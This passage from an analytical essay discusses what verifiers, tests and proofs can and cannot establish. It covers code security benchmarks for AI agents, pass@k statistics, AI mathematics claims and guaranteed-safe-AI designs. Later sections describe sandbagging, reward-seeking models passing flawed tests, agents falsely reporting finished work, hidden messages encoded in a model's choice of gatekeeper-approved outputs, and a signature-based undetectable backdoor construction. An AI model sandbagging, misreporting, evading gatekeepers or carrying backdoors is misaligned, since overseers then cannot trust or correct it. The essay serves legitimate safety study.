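If a price change makes some amounts a thousand times as common, the program still fails on at most one payment in a million. The thief makes one amount a billion times as common, so the formula allows a failure rate of up to 100%. The formula also sets no useful limit on failures when there are inputs that never occurred under the old conditions, because k is then infinite.

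The thief still has to find the amount. A login page also accepts only one password among trillions, and it is secure as long as attackers can find the right one only by trying them all. Faults in programs are usually easier to find. Attackers can often read the code, and they know which odd values tend to break programs, such as the false file size that crashed lean-zip's archive reader.

### Properties of one run and of several

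Testing cannot refute some requirements, even in principle. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. "Safety" here is a technical term and need not involve danger.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction precise in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite point, and nothing later can undo the violation. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of states. They proved that every property of runs combines a safety property with a liveness property.

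"The function never returns a list that is out of order" is a safety property, and a single bad output refutes it. "The function eventually returns a list" is a liveness property, which no test can refute because a function that has been running for an hour might still finish. Test suites avoid this problem by setting a time limit, since "returns within ten seconds" is a safety property.

Many security rules are also safety properties, such as the rule in *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. One run in which it does so is enough to show that the system violates the rule.

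Noninterference is the rule that secrets must not affect what an outsider can observe. A single test run cannot establish it, because the run doesn't show what the outsider would have seen if the secret had been different.

A test that judges each run separately can miss a program that leaks a secret. For example, three programs each hold one secret bit. The first always prints 0 and the second always prints 1, so neither reveals its bit. The third leaks its bit by printing it. When that bit is 0, the third program's run is identical to one of the first program's, and when it is 1, to one of the second's. A test that judges runs separately and correctly accepts the first two programs must therefore accept every run of the third.

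Clarkson and Schneider call such a rule a hyperproperty. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable *sets* of runs, so it can compare one run with another. Two runs are enough to show that a program without random choices violates noninterference, if they start from the same public input and different secrets and an outsider sees different results. A tester can look for such pairs, and a prover can treat two copies of the program as one larger program and prove an ordinary safety property about it. Clarkson and Schneider extended this proof method to rules that some fixed number of runs can refute.

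The method doesn't cover every rule about secrets. Some rules for programs that behave unpredictably require that many different secrets could have produced whatever an outsider sees. No finite set of runs can refute such a rule, because runs not yet observed might satisfy it.

### What types and proofs can establish

Types and proofs can rule out some attacks for every input. A memory-safe language stops a program from reading or writing outside the memory it has reserved, if the compiler and runtime are correct. To establish a safety property such as the network rule, a prover shows that the program starts in an acceptable state and that every step from an acceptable state leads to another acceptable state. Some type systems protect secrecy by tracking where secrets go and rejecting any program in which a secret could influence a public output.

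Such a guarantee covers only what the definition lets the outsider observe. One definition that Clarkson and Schneider discuss ignores whether the program finishes. A program can satisfy that definition even if it prints "done" when the secret bit is 0 and otherwise runs forever without printing anything, which lets anyone who waits a while guess the bit.

It is especially hard to keep a program's running time from revealing secrets. Suppose a program compares a guess with an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mismatch. Its answer is always correct, but a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure the difference can find the letters in turn, using at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses. Without the timing difference, the attacker might need to try all 26⁸ possible passwords, or about 209 billion.

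The usual defence is constant-time code, in which neither the sequence of operations nor the memory locations they use depend on a secret. The password check would compare all eight letters every time. However, most programming languages do not treat running time as part of a program's meaning, so a compiler that detects that the answer is already settled after the second letter may add the early exit back.

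To illustrate the general problem, Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. It can output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a rule that the set of possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A programmer can normally implement a design by picking any behaviour it permits, but this design permits outputting the secret every time, which breaks the rule. A compiler has the same freedom over timing, so the compiled program may leak a secret even if a proof shows that the program gives the right results, or that its source code takes constant time.

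*Breaking Bad* (2024), a study of how compilers break constant-time code, cites an attack on the cryptographic library curve25519-donna. The library's source code took constant time, but the version built with a Microsoft compiler did not. One remedy is a C compiler, cited in *Towards Efficient Verification of Constant-Time Cryptographic Implementations* (2024), with a machine-checked proof that it preserves constant-time behaviour. The proof still relies on assumptions about which operations take the same time on the processor whatever the data. DeepMind's proof about Signal does not cover timing attacks.

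### AI-written code scored for function and security

Several benchmarks run two sets of tests on the same AI-written program. Functional tests check that it does its job, and security tests attack it.

An early example is *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), which has 392 tasks, each of which is to write the server side of a web application. One task is a calculator that should return 5 for "3 + 4 − 2". A simple solution is to pass the user's text to the programming language's built-in evaluator, which gets sums right but also runs any command an attacker types. An attacker can also try to exhaust the server by requesting 10**10**10, a number with ten billion digits. Attacks written by experts succeeded against about half of the programs that passed the functional tests.

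Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested agents on larger projects. "Vibe coding" means letting an AI agent write software with little human review. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from real Python projects, each based on a feature that a developer once added with a security flaw and someone later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again. The agent that did best on the functional tests, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, passed them on 57.0% of the tasks but passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8%.

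One of its failures was a timing leak in Django's password check. When someone tries to log in with a username that doesn't exist, Django does as much work as it would for a real one, so that the response time doesn't reveal whether the username exists. The agent's version still gave the right answer to every login attempt, but it returned immediately if a real account had no usable password, so an attacker could tell from the fast response that the account existed.

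Newer models are much better at writing code that works, but the security of that code has improved less. In April 2026, the top entry on the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a leaderboard that the security company Endor Labs runs using the SusVibes tasks, was GPT-5.5 in the coding tool Cursor. It scored 84.9% for function and 24.0% for security.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six more recent models on 450 tasks in seven languages. Each of 150 real vulnerabilities was used in three tasks, in which the agent had to rewrite a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. The models passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, passed both these and the security tests on only 25.1%. The best model avoided a vulnerability in all three tasks only 12% of the time, so one secure answer is weak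 evidence that a model will avoid the same flaw in a slightly different task.

In one task, the agent had to write a service that reads files in YAML, a text format for structured data. Kimi K3 wrote 207 lines and 33 checks of its own, and its service passed all 14 functional tests. The service failed all four security tests because it used a YAML library's default setting, which creates whatever kinds of object the labels in a file specify. An attacker could exploit that setting by uploading a malicious file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe setting, which reads ordinary files just as well.

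A fourth benchmark gives a much more favourable result. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) ran Claude Code, an agent using Sonnet 5.5, five times on each of 48 tasks, and 86.7% of the attempts passed both sets of tests.

| Benchmark and instructions | Model | Passes functional tests | Passes both sets | Working programs that fail the security tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
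| SusVibes, general reminder | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| SusVibes, weakness named | Claude 4 Sonnet | 55.4% | 15.1% | 73% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, no reminder | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, one-sentence reminder | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 46.2% | 47% |
| 48 tasks, no request for security | Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2% | 86.7% | 8% |
| 48 tasks, request for security | Sonnet 5.5 | 88.8% | 87.9% | 1% |

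The range from 8% to 79% probably reflects differences between the tasks more than differences between the models. SusVibes and the Last Secure Code Benchmark use tasks where developers had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects. Their rates therefore don't show how often ordinary AI-written code is vulnerable. They also can't show that models are worse than people, because the original human code failed the security tests on every task. They do show that almost all the code can pass functional tests while most of the passing code is open to a known attack.

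The benefit of asking for secure code varies widely. When Wu and colleagues added a one-sentence request to each task, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs that passed both sets rose by 21.5 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by only 1.1. In SusVibes, even naming the exact type of weakness added just 3.3 points. On the 48 tasks, the request removed nearly all the insecure working programs, but more programs failed to work, so the share that passed both sets hardly changed.

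Results also varied by type of weakness. The six models passed both sets of tests in 34% of attempts at tasks about memory errors, but in only one of 144 attempts at tasks about exposing confidential information. Wu and colleagues conclude that models include the protections careful programmers would write anyway, such as a check on the length of an array, but fail to account for how people will use and attack the program. That is plausible, but a requirement that no model could guess would also produce near-zero scores for every model. A good programmer would ask which data are confidential if the specification didn't indicate it, but these agents had nobody to ask.

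Security experts read 120 failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including its vulnerability. Having seen the code in training usually raises a model's benchmark score, but here it can lower the score because the remembered code is insecure.

Models also copy flaws from the code around them. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested models on 20 gaps in real C and C++ projects, using two versions of each project that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's code compiled and resisted a known attack in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure, and in 42% when it was not. The average difference across five models was 35 percentage points. Telling the agents to be careful with existing code narrowed the difference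 but did not remove it.

When the researchers asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents found the flaw about 70% of the time. So they often knew enough to avoid the flaw but did not apply that knowledge while writing the code. A security score measured on clean projects may therefore be far too high for a company whose existing code has many flaws.

### Changed inputs and heavier loads

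A test suite runs a program on a fixed set of inputs and under fixed conditions, usually on one machine, with one version of each library and small amounts of data. Suppose a function's running time grows with the square of the number of items. If it handles 1,000 items in a millisecond, it will pass any ordinary test, but a million items will take nearly 17 minutes.

Such faults occur in AI-written code. In Wu and colleagues' audit, most of Qwen3.8-Max's failed attempts had problems that appeared when the program ran. These problems included page-building code with this quadratic growth, text searches that took extremely long on certain inputs, and deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. An attacker can trigger a slow case on purpose, so a lack of robustness can become a security flaw.

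The evidence on unusual inputs is more favorable to AI. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) had agents write new versions of standard Linux utilities, then fuzzed them alongside the latest human-written versions, which had presumably passed their own tests as well. Some of the AI versions failed, but they were typically as reliable as the human ones and often more so. These results are weak evidence about wrong answers or determined attackers, but they are a good reason not to assume that AI-written code is unusually fragile.

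### Adding security tests to the suite

Developers should add security tests to the suite, because a test for a known attack takes little compute to run and will catch the same mistake the next time a model makes it. A failed security test also proves that the program has a flaw. But as Sun and colleagues point out, the share of programs that pass is only an upper bound on the share that are secure.

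That bound can be far too high even when experts write the tests. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), a system that generates security tests automatically, attacked AI-written programs for the BaxBench tasks and marked more than twice as many of them insecure as the experts' tests had. A few of the extra verdicts may be wrong. The researchers found that attacks meant to exhaust a server were often unfair in both sets, exploiting limits that the task had never specified, but they checked all 71 new tests by hand and judged their overall quality high. A third set of attacks could find still more insecure programs.

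Partial coverage also protects less than it seems to. If a program has ten flaws and the tests have an independent 90% chance of catching each, the chance that they catch all ten is only about 35%, and an attacker needs one flaw that they missed. Attackers can see which flaws the common tests cover and concentrate on the others.

Security tests can be badly written, too. When Wu and colleagues reused tasks from an earlier collection, they found that many of its security tests searched the program's text instead of attacking the running program. In some cases, a vulnerable program could pass if it contained the right comments. The researchers rewrote the tests and confirmed that vulnerable code still failed them after they pasted in the lines of the real fix as comments.

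For many flaws, it is better to make a whole class of attack impossible and then check that the program does so. A rule that forbids the YAML library's unsafe setting takes a few lines to write and covers every file an attacker could upload, as long as the safe setting works as intended. Giving the operating system a command and its arguments as separate items, instead of one piece of text, prevents an attacker from adding a second command. Checking for timing leaks requires tests that compare runs, or a proof about the compiled code. No verifier can check confidentiality until someone has decided and written down who may see a customer's records.

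## From one verified result to a claim about the model's ability

When a sound verifier accepts an answer that a model could not have guessed or copied, the model and its tools can solve that problem at least some of the time, but one success doesn't show how often. If the model succeeds on its only try, we can rule out success rates below 5% with 95% confidence, because a model with a 5% success rate has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first try. If it succeeds once in 100 tries, we can rule out only rates below about 0.05% at the same confidence level.

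A run of failures sets an upper limit on the model's success rate in the same way, but the limit is loose. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a rate of up to 26%. The limit also applies only to the prompt, tools and budget that the model had.

### Why a model may fail at something it can do

The distinction between having an ability and displaying it goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied it to machines, arguing that a system may fail because something keeps it from showing what it knows rather than because it lacks the knowledge.

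A prompt can impose such a limit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that its prompt tells models not to modify the tests because the project's original tests will grade the patch. Without that instruction, a model might reorganise the code sensibly, rename a function those tests call, and fail.

A model's score also depends on its tools and computing environment. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the token limits, the environments in which models work and the software that connects them to the benchmark. When it retested key models, their scores rose significantly. Because Epoch AI changed three things at once, nobody can tell which helped most, but some of the earlier failures must have been due to the set-up.

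A model can also fail a problem it could have solved because it runs out of tokens or time. In its tests on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions, Epoch AI ends a run at one million tokens even if the model has not submitted an answer. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), which tests models on puzzles written by people, allows 600 seconds per call, and models tend to run out of time on the puzzles they find hardest. Suppose a slow model finishes 80 of 100 puzzles and solves 60. Its score is 75% if the evaluator ignores the unfinished puzzles and 60% if they count as failures. With unlimited time it would score between 60% and 80%, but to reach 75% it would have to solve 15 of the 20 puzzles it found hardest.

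A short budget does not explain every failure. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models long programming tasks, with two to four hours for each step. Only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no shortcoming. More time alone would probably not have helped in those cases, though an instruction to keep checking might have.

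A model may also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave models an arithmetic test along with documents indicating that developers would remove the skill if they scored high. Several models scored lower than they could have. A verifier can't distinguish deliberate mistakes from accidental ones, so detecting sandbagging requires a comparison, such as between a model's scores with and without a reason to do badly.

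### At least one success, or success every time

Suppose a model passes a task with probability p, independently on each attempt. Over k attempts:

*chance that at least one passes = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

*chance that all pass = pᵏ*

Researchers usually write the probability of at least one success in k attempts as pass@k, and the probability that all k succeed as pass^k. If a model has a 70% chance of success on each of five independent attempts, its pass@5 is 99.8% and its pass^5 is 17%. The gap widens with more attempts, so a score means little unless it comes with the number of attempts and whether one or all of them had to succeed.

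The two measures also depend on how the successes are spread over the tasks. The table shows three models that all average 70%.

| How the 70% average arises | At least one of five attempts passes | All five pass |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 70% chance | 99.8% | 17% |
| Half the tasks always succeed and the rest have a 40% chance | 96% | 51% |
| 70% of the tasks always succeed and the rest never do | 70% | 70% |

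Because a proof checker can pick out a correct proof, someone searching for one needs the model to succeed only once and would prefer the model in the top row. Someone who lets a model answer customers unsupervised needs every answer to be right and would prefer the model in the bottom row.

Real models can differ in how consistently they solve the tasks they can solve. Zeng and colleagues ran each model four times on each of 69 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 17.8% of its runs and Gemini 4 Argon in 10.1%, but Gemini solved more of the tasks at least once, 27.5% against 24.6%. Counting only the tasks that each model solved at least once, Fable succeeded in about 72% of its runs and Gemini in about 37%. With so few tasks, the difference in how many they solved could be chance, but the difference in consistency is large.

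*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that most people can answer, grouped into families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and in every family they were right at least once. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 86%, ranging from 81% to 92%. The least consistent of the 18 models scored 80 percentage points lower when it had to succeed consistently than when it had to succeed only once. Kelly and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks measure a model's best performance without showing its worst.

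Each family was built from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam is harder for models than a random set of easy questions would be. These figures therefore don't estimate how often models fail on simple questions in general. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were on visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text. But both measures used the same questions, so the selection can't explain the drop from 97% to 86%.

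A drop like this matters most when tasks depend on each other. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will answer twenty questions without a mistake only 54% of the time.

### Problems tried and problems solved

Suppose one company's model solves all ten problems it is given, and another's solves ten out of 1,000. If both companies publish only the successes, each announcement will show only that a model can solve ten hard problems. But the first model would probably solve an eleventh, while the second would have about a 1% chance.

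Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's August announcement of ten results gave the cost of the solutions but not the number of problems the model had failed to solve. The following month, a group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study asked for this number. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that a company releasing many results at once state how many problems of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve, and explain how it chose the problems. For each result, it also recommends reporting the model's name, the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost.

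OpenAI consulted the group before its October release and published some of this information. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and the release covered 372 of them, or 9%. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI presents 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Full solutions therefore make up about 6% of the problems tried.

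The day after the release, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that "we know nothing about the failure rate". The figure of 4,000 resolves much of that complaint. His objection that outsiders don't know the procedure is stronger, since only ten of the proofs came with their prompts.

A success rate also depends on which problems are on the list. Leech and colleagues contrast October's 9% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. October's list may have been harder, so the fall does not mean that the model got worse. A company could also raise its rate by leaving out problems it expects the model to fail.

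Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The 9% is therefore closer to a success rate for one attempt than to a limit on what the model could do with many, and a failure on one of the other 3,600 or so problems is weak evidence that the model can't solve it. But at least one famous result, the model's proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, is an exception. The proof was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis at the time, and OpenAI says it did not come from the company's standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more computing than the average result.

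A mathematician with a new problem of the same kind should start from the 9% or 6% figure. A few dozen correct solutions would have been enough to show that AI can do research mathematics at all, and the number of failures hardly matters to that question.

### Whose ability a result shows

First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems that leading mathematicians had solved without publishing the answers. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten in February 2026. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI judges that at least five of the attempts have a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had also thought the attempt on the second problem was likely correct, until outside mathematicians found otherwise.

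OpenAI describes the human supervision as limited, but people sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising. They also passed on experts' feedback and asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They arranged exchanges with ChatGPT to check and format the work, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. The model was also still in training. An early version solved two of the five problems and later versions solved the others, so a single version may not have solved all five.

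An expert who chooses among a model's attempts can greatly increase how often the submitted proof is right. If 30% of the model's proofs are right, and the expert picks a right one out of three whenever there is one, the submitted proof will be right 66% of the time. With the same model, a user who can't tell a right proof from a wrong one would submit a right one 30% of the time.

OpenAI admits that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* calls it a "chaotic sprint" with rule-breaking human prompts. It also reports that OpenAI now believes a simple prompting strategy would be enough for such problems. This is the right claim to test because a fixed prompt leaves little room for human help. A fair test would need new problems, since mathematicians have publicly discussed the answers to the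 original ten.

In other systems, most of the help comes from software. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator scores each version, and a search program keeps the good ones to build on. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method. People had chosen the problem and written the evaluator. The results got worse when the developers removed the evolutionary search or used only a smaller language model, so both the search and the stronger model contributed.

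Removing one part of a system at a time can show whether that part matters, but not how to divide the credit between the parts. Suppose a system solves 40% of problems with feedback from a checker and 2% without it, and the checker can't solve any on its own. Removing the model loses 40 percentage points and removing the feedback loses 38, which adds up to 78, although the system only scored 40. The 38 points are counted twice because they require both the model and the feedback, so they can't be credited to either one alone.

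In practice, a report should attribute the result to the whole system and describe its parts. Zeng and colleagues, for example, note that their scores reflect each model together with the software that runs it as an agent. A company that buys access to the model alone should not expect it to match a system that also had a search program, a checker and a team of mathematicians.

### Whether success on checkable work carries over

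Marcus thinks that OpenAI's mathematical model could be a step towards general intelligence, or merely a clever use of Lean and synthetic data "in a verifiable domain with no generality whatsoever". There is reason to expect some generality, because finding a long proof requires the model to plan, notice its own mistakes and abandon ideas that don't work, which should also help with a business plan or a historical argument. But a model that learned mathematics with a checker's help may depend on feedback that it won't have in those other tasks.

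A model's success rate can differ widely between two kinds of programming task, even when automatic checks grade both. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 45.8% of its runs on Zeng and colleagues' optimisation tasks, which ask the agent to make existing code faster without changing its output. It completed only 1.3% of its runs on version upgrades, where the agent builds a system and then adapts it to a series of new releases.

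Studies of reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks have also had mixed results. Huan and colleagues reported in 2025 that most of the reasoning models they examined had improved in mathematics without improving similarly elsewhere. In a controlled comparison using only mathematical data, reinforcement learning improved the model on other tasks too, whereas training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at them. But a program could also score most of those other tasks, so this is better evidence about transfer between subjects than about transfer to work that no program can check.

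*Multi-step SWE* shows how well agents judge their own work when they can't see the final check, though it doesn't test uncheckable work either. Each task has 5 to 15 steps, and each step starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. In one task, the agent first writes an interpreter for Lua 5.1, then upgrades it in later steps, as far as version 5.5. The agent often gets some public tests, but hidden tests usually decide whether the step passes.

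The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed 18.5% of its runs, and 38 of the 69 tasks were never completed by any model. If steps had passed or failed independently, Claude Opus 5.5 would have completed a typical eight-step task about 1% of the time, so the failures were clustered. Across all nine models, a step passed 70% of the time after a success and 14% of the time after a failure. Early mistakes may have spoiled the later work, or some tasks may have been difficult throughout. Zeng and colleagues suggest starting each step from a correct solution to the earlier ones to separate the two explanations, but have not yet done so.

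The agents' own reports were a poor guide to their success. Steps that an agent reported as complete, with no shortcomings named, failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more informative, with failure rates of 26% for those steps and 43% for all its steps. For most steps, a single failed check counted as failure of the whole step, so much of the rejected code may still have been useful. But when there is no verifier, a user may have only the agent's report, and for most of these models it would add little information about whether the work succeeded.

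Agents often went wrong because they tested their work against their own reading of the instructions. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote web page layout software that passed every public test but got the sizes of some elements wrong. Only two of the public tests covered that kind of element, compared with 22 of the hidden ones. In successful runs, agents more often found an independent standard to test against. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 built a separate set of conformance tests and fixed the bugs they revealed, but a model writing a business plan can't do the same because no such tests exist.

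Human judgement supports the same conclusion, since the maintainers METR consulted would reject about half of the AI patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. Success on tasks that a program can check is still a good reason to try a model on similar work that no program can check. The model will probably succeed less often on that work, and people have to judge a sample of it to find out how much less often.

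## Why correct output does not certify a safe model

People who ask whether a model is safe want to know, among other things, whether it is honest, stays within the limits its users have set, and behaves the same when nobody is watching. These are dispositions, which concern what the model would do across many situations, most of which have not arisen. A verifier checks only a single output. A model could produce any number of accepted outputs and still lie in the next situation, so no number of acceptances proves that a model is honest.

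No number of passed tests proves that a model is competent or that its motives are good. Passes can still be evidence of competence, because a model that lacks a skill will usually fail some of a random sample of tasks. Motives are harder to infer, because two models with different motives may do equally well on every task. Suppose an honest model tries to do what its users want, and a reward-seeker tries to do whatever it thinks its grader, the process that scores its work, will accept. If each passes 99% of the tests, a thousand passes give no evidence about which model produced them. If the tests are flawed, passes can even be evidence of reward-seeking. A reward-seeker that guesses which answer a badly worded test checks for might pass 99.5% of the time while the honest model still passes 99%. A thousand passes in a row would then be about 150 times as likely from the reward-seeker as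 from the honest model.

A model's behaviour when unobserved is especially hard to check, since any check is a form of observation. The 3/n bound on a failure rate assumes that the tests resemble real use, and that assumption fails if the model can tell the two apart. The requirement that a model behave the same whether or not it is observed is also a comparison between runs, like noninterference. To test it, someone has to control whether the model believes it is being watched and produce two runs that differ only in that belief.

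### A proof of safety for every output

One reply accepts all this and denies that it matters. If a model can affect the world only through outputs that come with a proof of safety, its motives are irrelevant, just as nobody needs to know how a prover found a valid proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, gives this reply its full form. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, summarises and defends it in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*. The design has three parts:

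- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world, including what its builders are uncertain about.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks a proof that the output meets the specification, according to the world model.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, calls the checking program a "gatekeeper" in a comment on Ammann's post. The AI system may run any computation, but its solution is released only if the gatekeeper accepts the proof.

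The proof can be limited to the near future. Ammann describes a design that pairs an untrusted controller with a simple, trusted one. Before each move, a gatekeeper checks only that the trusted controller could still recover afterwards. Suppose an AI model drives a van at 20 metres per second, and a trusted program can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the gatekeeper allows a move only when at least 40 metres of clear road would remain after it, the van will not hit any stationary obstacle on its map, whatever the model outputs.

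Approved outputs could still carry hidden messages. If a task has 1,024 acceptable solutions, the model's choice among them can convey ten bits. Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the model can only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. But over a thousand such tasks, a model could still send a message of about 125 characters by choosing which to answer.

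The reply is logically sound. If the world model is accurate and the specification rules out every relevant harm, a proof protects people from a malicious model as well as a clumsy one. Critics doubt that anyone can supply such a world model and specification.

### Modelling the world and specifying harm

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used property-based testing tool, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that using a world model still requires someone to show that it matches reality, which is complicated and partly unknown. The proof about the van doesn't help if a pedestrian steps out ten metres ahead and the world model contains no pedestrians.

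Ammann answers that a world model can be right without being exact. A model in which the temperature stays below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that could happen and probably for more. The van's model could allow for a pedestrian stepping out at any point along the road. But if that might happen 2.5 metres ahead, the van can't safely exceed 5 metres per second, even on an empty street. A model broad enough to be sound may therefore rule out most useful actions. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that useful sound models are feasible "risible".

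The two sides disagree most concretely about DNA synthesis machines, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus. Max Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that these machines should verify that the DNA is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that they meant something much simpler, a list of permitted sequences that a biosafety board might draw up. A machine can check a sequence against a list, but the proof would cover only that check, and the board would have to judge which sequences are harmful.

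Ammann suggests a more ambitious rule. A program would model how each protein in a virus interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any of these interactions could let the virus into a cell. She accepts that this would also block some helpful gene therapies. Even if the modelling worked, the rule would cover only viruses that infect human cells. It could still allow a gene that makes bacteria produce a toxin, or a virus that destroys crops. Someone would have to think of each harm and add it to the specification, and no proof can show that the list is complete.

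Ammann defends specifications by arguing that they need not capture human values as a whole. They can list the states that a particular system must avoid. Because they are explicit, many people can inspect them and AI tools can search them for gaps, which is an advantage over a safety rule that exists only in a model's training. The approach works best where engineers already know what failure looks like, and Ammann's examples are electrical grids, supply chains and research processes. She concedes that it does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. One commenter asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it.

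That concession greatly narrows the reply, since much of the concern about models' motives involves systems that talk to people. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, and the dangers of advanced AI to argue that they are necessary, though he adds that these are often different people. He is less fair about Ammann's plan to monitor systems while they run. He considers it pointless for anyone who believes in the guarantee, but the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring is meant to detect signs that the world model is wrong so that a backup system can take over.

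Progress since 2024 has mostly been in writing proofs. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has a programme based on these ideas. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the original aim was to show that frontier AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical domains. One strand was to use machine learning to develop a general-purpose workflow for this, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists that strand as cancelled. ARIA (2025) says it expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable.

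That expectation was right for proofs. Ammann's defence cited a rise from 26% to 63% on the miniF2F benchmark within a year as rapid progress. Agents have since formalised Fermat's Last Theorem and proved security properties of Signal's core library. But the only physical thing the Signal proof had to describe was a processor, which engineers had designed to follow written rules. Faster proving does not show that a description of a city or a human body is accurate.

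### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers can also try to prove properties of the network itself rather than of each output. A simple method replaces each input with a range and works out the range of every later value. Suppose the input lies between 0 and 1, two internal units each copy it, and the output is the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0, but the method ignores the link between the two units, so it shows only that the output lies between −1 and 1. Better methods track how the values are related, which gives tighter ranges but takes more computing.

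Omohundro accepts that such methods suit simpler networks and are unlikely to be practical for transformers, the design behind today's language models, so he prefers gatekeepers. Hatfield-Dodds likewise argues that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Because computers round numbers, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic also may not hold for the program that runs. In the common 64-bit floating-point format, for example, adding 1 to 10¹⁷ leaves the number unchanged.

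Larger and faster verification tools would not be enough to prove that a model is honest. These tools prove numerical facts, such as that no small change to a given image will change the label a network gives it. Whether a statement is honest depends on what the model believes and what it expects the listener to conclude, and researchers have no agreed way to express either as a numerical condition on the network.

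### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a customer could find one in a model that someone else trained. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a program that approves or refuses loans. The company trains it so that a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the amount, gets the loan approved, and then sells these changes to applicants.

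Their first construction works on any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In outline, the altered program checks whether certain digits of the input form a valid signature for the rest. If so, it gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it runs the original classifier. Someone who can run both versions but not read their code would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which they differ, so the bank's tests would all give the same results as before.

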